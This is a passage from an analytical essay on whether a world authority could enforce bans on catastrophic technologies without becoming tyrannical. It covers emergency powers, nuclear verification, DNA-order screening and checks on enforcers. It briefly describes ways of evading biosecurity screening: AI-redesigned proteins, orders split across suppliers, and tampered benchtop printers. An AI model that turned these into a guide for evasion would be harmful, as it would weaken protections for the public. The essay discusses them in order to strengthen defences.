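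Autocracies are especially weak when the government causes the danger. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told its public nothing for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. An authority that punished people for reporting bad news would struggle to notice its own mistakes, including those that Bostrom calls type 0.

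All this evidence concerns ordinary disasters, in which saving most people counts as success. No study can show how well autocracies would prevent even one release of an engineered pathogen anywhere on Earth. A police state might be worse at handling floods but better at monitoring laboratories, though the Soviet Union used some of the laboratories it closely monitored to make anthrax.

### Whether governments give emergency powers back

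*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, a country with a 4 per cent chance of erosion in a normal year would have a 7 per cent chance in a year with an emergency. Part of this link may exist because wars and riots lead to emergencies and also damage democracy directly, or because leaders who already want more power are quicker to declare an emergency.

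The COVID-19 pandemic seems to fit the pattern. The pro-democracy organisation International IDEA concluded that many countries had become more authoritarian while trying to contain the virus, according to the blog post *The Precautionary Principle* (2022).

Governments sometimes give up emergency powers. Britain postponed elections during the Second World War and gave ministers control over property and labour, but in 1945 Winston Churchill held an election, lost it and left office. Compulsory wartime identity cards lasted until 1952. In France, the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015 ended after almost two years, but parliament first wrote several of its police powers into ordinary law. The United States still annually renews an emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, which it uses mainly as a basis for sanctions.

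Germany is the worst case. After a fire in the parliament building in February 1933, a decree suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and let the police imprison people without trial. It stayed in force until the Allies defeated the Nazis in 1945.

Even a low rate of failure would matter for a world authority, because no foreign army could overthrow it the way the Allies overthrew the Nazi regime in Germany.

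### Who decides that there is an emergency

Scholars of international relations use the word *securitisation* for presenting a problem as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept measures it would normally reject. According to the theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, presenting a problem this way moves decisions from ordinary politics, where opponents can demand evidence and delay a vote, to whoever handles emergencies, whether or not the threat is real.

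People who study existential risk often call their aim "existential security". Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Existential Security* whether this means "Safeguarding Humanity or Globalising Power?" In the same issue of *Global Policy*, Bernstein (2023), in *Existential security and the governance challenge*, writes of the "antinomies of securitisation". An antinomy is a conflict between two claims that both seem justified. For example, governments may ignore a danger until someone calls it a threat to survival, but once they believe that, they may stop listening to objections.

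Olaf Corry suggested in 2012 that governments can manage a problem as a risk, by changing the conditions that produce it, instead of treating it as a threat they must defeat. Air-traffic rules, building codes and laboratory inspections work this way. They can be intrusive, but governments don't have to suspend parliament to maintain them. This approach works better against accidents than against people who want to cause a disaster.

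The estimates also depend on who makes them. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that most influential work on existential risk comes from a small group with unusual values. Under one standard definition in the field, an existential catastrophe includes any failure to reach the highest possible level of technology. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without much technical progress would then be a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. By that definition, a global ban on a technology could itself be a catastrophe, even without any tyranny.

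They are also wary of multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. They cite an estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in future even if humanity never left Earth. If so, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10 million lives on average. A planner who relied on such calculations could justify ruining millions of lives now for a benefit that nobody could detect. The rule at the start of this section avoids part of this problem, because extinction and permanent tyranny affect the same future people and *L* compares only the two. But the rule ignores temporary oppression, the harm that people alive today would be most likely to suffer.

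Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that a recommended response does more harm than good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, use a wider range of methods and let the public share in the judgement. They accept that a view can be unpopular and still be right. The public may also be more willing than the experts to accept harsh measures, at least after a disaster, as Bostrom expects.

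The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way for ordinary people to take part in these decisions without estimating probabilities. A citizens' assembly, chosen by lot, would hear from experts and then ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, would reduce the risk enough, is no harsher than necessary, and is consistent with how society treats other risks. Birch applied these tests to border and school closures during the pandemic. An assembly could also apply them to chip inspections, and its members might notice that they already accept similar rules for banks and pharmacies. It would have more difficulty with an engineered pathogen, because the experts might be unable to explain the danger without telling its members how to create the pathogen.

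## Can enforcement be strong without being tyrannical?

An enforcement treaty's design affects how much it adds to the risk of lasting tyranny. Some designs divide the enforcer's power or make that power easier to challenge. Others reduce what the enforcer has to do, for example by controlling supplies instead of people or by making an attack less harmful.

### States that restrain one another

Daniel Deudney thinks anarchy between states and a hierarchy above them are both dangerous, because wars between states can kill people and so can a state that nobody can resist. Arguments about world government often offer only these two choices. He calls his alternative *negarchy*, which, according to a review published by the Carnegie Council, means order that comes mainly from mutual restraints.

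*The Philadelphian system* (2009) uses the American union between 1787 and 1861 as its historical example. The federal army was tiny and most armed men belonged to state militias, so neither the federal government nor any one state could easily subdue the others.

Deudney (2016) argues in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* that nuclear weapons make it necessary to escape anarchy but block the usual way of doing so, which was for a strong group to conquer and rule its neighbours. Nuclear-armed states can destroy one another far more easily than they can conquer one another. A world government would also have no foreign enemies, so Deudney thinks it would not need the army that makes an ordinary state dangerous to its own people.

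Deudney (2024) explains the idea with an analogy in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*. Scholars often compare states to billiard balls, which can collide without breaking. Deudney says nuclear weapons have made states more like eggs, which need a carton rather than a bigger billiard ball.

To build the carton, countries would first count all the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which would roughly fill a school gymnasium, and stop producing plutonium. They would then dismantle their nuclear weapons but keep a *recessed deterrent*, the means to rebuild them. The rebuilding sites would be isolated, heavily fortified, alike in every country and open to the other countries' monitors.

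If rebuilding took 60 days and monitors noticed it within five, the other countries would have 55 days to negotiate or catch up. The country that started first would be only five days ahead, and no leader would have to decide within minutes whether to launch. More than one authority would have to approve any use of a weapon, and leaders who broke the rules would face trial. The union itself would have almost no armed force, and any member could leave.

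Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, makes two main objections to Deudney's approach. First, warheads are small and easy to hide, and in 1946 the American military chiefs thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was too weak. To find hidden warheads, the union would need more and more of the powers of a state, until it became the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. Second, he doubts that the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials ran the union, or that Russia and China would disarm if American officials ran it.

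The recessed deterrent partly answers the first objection, because a country with ten hidden warheads could not be sure of destroying dozens of fortified sites before other countries rebuilt their weapons. The second objection is harder to answer, but it applies at least as strongly to the world state that Craig thinks necessary, since a government that won't trust foreign officials to inspect its weapons will hardly trust them to own all the weapons.

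Mutual restraint works well for weapons that only states can build, from rare and detectable materials. It would work badly for pathogens, which give off no radiation and could be regrown in a laboratory within days. It also protects governments better than it protects people. The American union kept its states fairly safe from one another for over seventy years, but by 1860 about four million people in it were slaves.

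### A state and a society that grow together

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that written rules are not enough to keep a strong state from oppressing its people. A state much stronger than society becomes despotic, while one much weaker cannot keep order, and people live with feuds or under rigid customs. Liberty survives only in a corridor between these extremes, where state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

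One of their examples is ancient Athens. As the city's government grew more capable, its citizens gained the power to vote once a year on exiling someone for ten years, which they could use against a politician who was becoming too powerful.

A world inspectorate could gain its powers on the day a treaty took effect, but the journalists, judges, trade unions and independent scientists who might keep it in check are mostly organised within countries, and many governments restrict them. The villages Ostrom studied kept their guards accountable partly because villagers knew the guards and could dismiss them. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, governments should give the inspectorate its powers in stages, adding each power only when outsiders can check the previous one.

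This is good advice for a danger that develops over decades, but it is less useful if the first warning comes a few days before an attack. Their evidence also comes from countries with neighbours, so it can't show whether the corridor would be wide enough for an authority without neighbours.

### Checking DNA orders instead of biologists

Anyone can look up the genetic sequence of smallpox, but turning that text into physical DNA usually means ordering it from a company. Companies can therefore catch a dangerous project by screening orders, without anyone having to watch biologists at work. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how companies compare an order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fill, delay or reject the order.

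DNA has a four-letter alphabet, so there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters. If a DNA order shares a 50-letter stretch with a listed virus, the match is almost certainly not due to chance. The order may still be harmless, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so a specialist may have to review it.

Screening for resemblances has become less reliable. In October 2025, researchers reported that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening software missed them, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The screening companies sent out fixes before the study appeared.

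From 13 October 2026, the American standard was due to require companies to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

Many of the largest companies screen orders voluntarily. American policy in 2026 covers federally funded research, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover everyone else. Early in the year, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do this. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, companies would have to verify customers' identities and undergo audits, with fines of up to $750,000. They would also have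 to help detect buyers who split a dangerous order between several companies. The bill was still going through the Senate when ChinaTalk discussed it after the July attack on Hugging Face.

About a third of the world's DNA providers are in China, and an American law would not directly bind them. But foreign companies want American customers, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that making screening a condition of selling in the United States could spread it without a treaty. This works less well on companies that sell only in their own country.

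*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through.

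To see why that uncertainty matters, imagine that 80 per cent of companies screen and that each of them catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders:

| What the attacker does | Chance of getting the DNA |
|---|---|
| Orders from one company chosen at random | 28% |
| Orders from five companies chosen at random, and nobody reports a refusal | 81% |
| Orders from a company known not to screen | 100% |

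If companies reported every refusal and the police acted immediately, an attacker who tried one company after another would usually fail at the first. Without such reports, screening with 80 per cent coverage would stop careless attackers but not persistent ones. Screening has the same weakest-link problem as a treaty, but its weakest link is a company, which a government can usually regulate.

Benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, threaten this chokepoint because their owners don't have to order DNA from anyone. Manufacturers could design the machines to check each sequence against a database before printing it, and could sell machines and chemical refills only to customers they had vetted. But an owner could tamper with the machine or resell it, and inspectors might then have to keep track of thousands of machines. As the machines become able to print longer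 pieces of DNA, attackers will have less need to order from companies. AI chips could similarly lose their value as a chokepoint if training keeps getting cheaper.

### Proving that a warhead is real without showing it

An airport sniffer dog can detect explosives in a suitcase without revealing anything else in it. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term *structured transparency* for arrangements that let people use information only for one agreed purpose. In an inspection, the inspector learns only whether the other side has kept the rule, and can trust the answer.

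If a country promises to destroy 100 nuclear warheads, inspectors have to know that the objects it destroys are real warheads, but the country won't let them see the design. One solution is an *information barrier*, a computer that measures the object and reports only "yes" or "no".

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that showed how such a barrier could fail. Contestants had to write a program that looked honest to expert readers but secretly accepted fake warheads. In the winning entry, a small change in how much data the program analysed let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

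Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in 2014 that relies on physics instead of software. Inspectors fire neutrons through the object at a row of detectors, which count how many get through. Before the test, the owner secretly sets each detector to a starting count, chosen so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. With invented numbers and three detectors, it works like this:

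| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret starting count | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| Neutrons through a real warhead | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Total the inspector sees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutrons through a fake | 20 | 65 | 30 |
| Total the inspector sees | 100 | 115 | 100 |

A real warhead always gives 100, 100, 100, so the inspector learns nothing about its design. The owner might cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses which to use on the object and which on a warhead known to be real, perhaps one taken from a missile in service. If the owner has prepared one set to suit a fake, there is an even chance in each round that the inspector will use it on the real warhead and expose the cheating. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about 3 per cent.

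This could ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman described, in which inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. The screening service SecureDNA applies a similar idea to DNA orders. It compares each order with its list of hazards in encrypted form, so it doesn't see the order and the customer doesn't see the list.

But the warhead test can't prove that the country isn't hiding other warheads, and it can't conceal how many objects the country has brought for inspection. It also needs a warhead that everyone agrees is real. Structured transparency therefore helps most at declared sites and does little to find secret ones.

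It also doesn't make the rule itself fair. A government could use the same methods to search every phone for a banned book and learn nothing else about the owners. People might accept such a search more readily because it intrudes less than reading everyone's messages, and the government could later search for more books.

### Making attacks less harmful

People would need less enforcement if they could protect themselves. Assadi discusses this possibility while asking more broadly whether people can choose their future or competition will determine it. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland could support more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread across most of the world, although hardly anyone would have chosen that outcome.

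Assadi identifies three ways to escape this kind of pressure. A world government could ban a practice that almost nobody wants but that gives its users an advantage. Many states could agree to ban it. Or defence could become so strong that each community could safely ignore its competitors, as hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands could before ships were good enough to reach them. If each of the three had an independent 30 per cent chance of happening, there would be a 34 per cent chance that none of them did. Strong defence is attractive because it could replace both the world government and the agreement.

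Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme of this kind, called *d/acc*, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive and decentralised. D/acc is a version of Bostrom's differential technological development, which puts protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. A government could set those priorities by decree, but Buterin prefers defences such as air filters, vaccines and secure software, which people can adopt without giving anyone more power over them.

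Protective research can also produce safer substitutes. New chemicals made it much easier to give up CFCs. Since 1978 an American programme has helped to convert or close about 100 research reactors and similar facilities that used bomb-grade uranium, often by developing a fuel unsuitable for bombs. Once hospitals can get medical isotopes made without bomb-grade uranium, fewer people have a reason to resist a ban on it.

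Imperfect defences can still stop an outbreak of disease. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner indoor air halves that number while masks cut the rest by 40 per cent, each will infect 0.9 others on average and the outbreak will shrink. A country that refused to install filters would have more illness, but it could not undo the protection elsewhere, so countries with good enough defences would not have to depend on the most careless one.

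The same measures would fail against a disease that normally spread from each case to twelve people, because each case would still lead to 3.6 more. Mirror bacteria might also infect crops and wild animals, and air filters can't protect a forest. Defence against missiles may cost too much. If an attacker can add a missile for 10 and the defender needs four interceptors at 5 each to stop it, the attacker can bankrupt the defender by building more. A missile shield that worked might tempt its owner to attack first, which would recreate Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario.

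Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will eventually favour defence, and Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In January 2025 he suggested that if advanced AI became dangerous before defences were ready, governments might need to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Under his proposal, large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed permission every week. Each permission would apply to all such chips worldwide, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

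### Limits on what an enforcer may do

Buterin's all-or-nothing rule would prevent an enforcer from singling out a rival, as Anthropic suspected the American government of doing in June 2026. Most international bodies have to rely on written limits, which work only if someone outside the body can interpret and uphold them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Pogge would give central institutions final authority in some areas and leave it with states in others. An enforcer with a narrow mandate could, for example, stop work on engineered pathogens but have no say over taxes or elections. The UN Security Council's mandate is also limited, since it can impose sanctions or authorise force only in response to aggression or a threat to peace. But the Council itself decides what counts as a threat. In 2014 it decided that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa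 was one. That was probably useful, but a worse Council could decide that a protest movement was a threat too.

The European Commission's competition department is under tighter control. Its officials can search a company's offices without warning, and the Commission can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide sales. This is roughly a level 5 power, but the Commission has no police. If a company refuses to let the officials in, national police have to help them, and a national court can refuse a search that is arbitrary or excessive. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

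European courts can also cancel the Commission's fines. In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion. Intel appealed, and in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a ruling that had cancelled the fine. The courts took fifteen years to reach that final decision. In a case about an engineered pathogen, inspectors would have to stop the work first, and a court would have to decide within days whether it could resume. The court would also need to see secret evidence, and the United States and China would both have to accept its judgment.

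People on Security Council sanctions lists have had much weaker protection. In 2001 the Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his money without giving him a hearing. He had no UN court to appeal to, so he went to the European courts, which ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his rights. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases, and it removed Kadi from the list in 2012.

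Under a supermajority rule, a decision needs the support of well over half of the members, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, which makes it harder for a narrow majority to misuse the enforcer. Expiry dates force members to reconsider powers they have granted. The effect of both depends on what happens when the members can't agree:

| Decision | What happens without agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
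| Sanctions on Iraq, imposed in 1990 | They continue | The United States and Britain could block attempts to lift them, and most lasted until 2003 |
| Experts monitoring sanctions on North Korea | Their mandate expires | Russia vetoed its renewal in 2024 |
| Relief from sanctions on Iran, agreed in 2015 | The sanctions return if a member reports a serious breach | They returned in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections |
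| Challenge inspections for chemical weapons | The inspection goes ahead | No member has ever demanded one |

An expiry date would have protected Iraqis from sanctions that two governments could keep in place indefinitely, but the expiry date on the monitoring of North Korea let one government shut it down. A better design might let inspections continue unless a large majority voted to stop them, while penalties and emergency powers would lapse unless a majority renewed them.

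Even this design needs members that can resist the enforcer. If one government appointed the judges and commanded the inspectors, it could ignore the expiry dates. Divided control is more secure when the parties sharing it have interests that really differ, for instance if rival powers each have to approve a raid. But each rival can then protect its own laboratories by refusing, as China and the United States could under MIRI's treaty.

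### Leaving the enforcer without leaving the ban

The right to leave is the strongest check a member has, because it doesn't require anyone else's agreement. Britain used it to leave the European Union, and Deudney would include it in his nuclear union. But the federation of European rulers that the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed in 1713 would have been irrevocable, and its members would have joined forces against any ruler who broke the treaty.

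Saint-Pierre's rule suits a universal ban better, because a ban on engineered pathogens isn't universal if a country can leave and then lawfully make them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it first tested a nuclear bomb.

One partial solution is to make leaving a treaty expensive. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should first deposit a large sum, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. In the earlier example with 100 states, a state gained 7 by leaving, so a deposit of more than 7 would keep it in. Keeping a deposit costs the other members nothing, whereas tariffs often hurt the countries that impose them. But the members would need a bank they all trusted, and a government that thought a weapon was essential to its survival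 might willingly lose the money.

Another option is to separate the ban from the body that enforces it. A government can withdraw from the Genocide Convention, but genocide would still be illegal under general international law. Similarly, a country could leave a corrupt inspectorate, perhaps for a rival that the other members also recognised, and still be bound by the ban on pathogens. This would protect countries that objected only to the inspectors, but some might choose the most lenient inspectorate, as companies sometimes choose lenient auditors.

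Neither solution stops a government that wants to do the forbidden work. If the work needs scarce supplies, the other countries can let that government leave and refuse to sell to it. If it already has everything it needs, they must either accept the danger or use force, and if they use force, its right to leave means very little. They could promise to stop only the forbidden work and otherwise let the country govern itself, but the country would have to trust them to keep that promise or count on them being too divided to do more.
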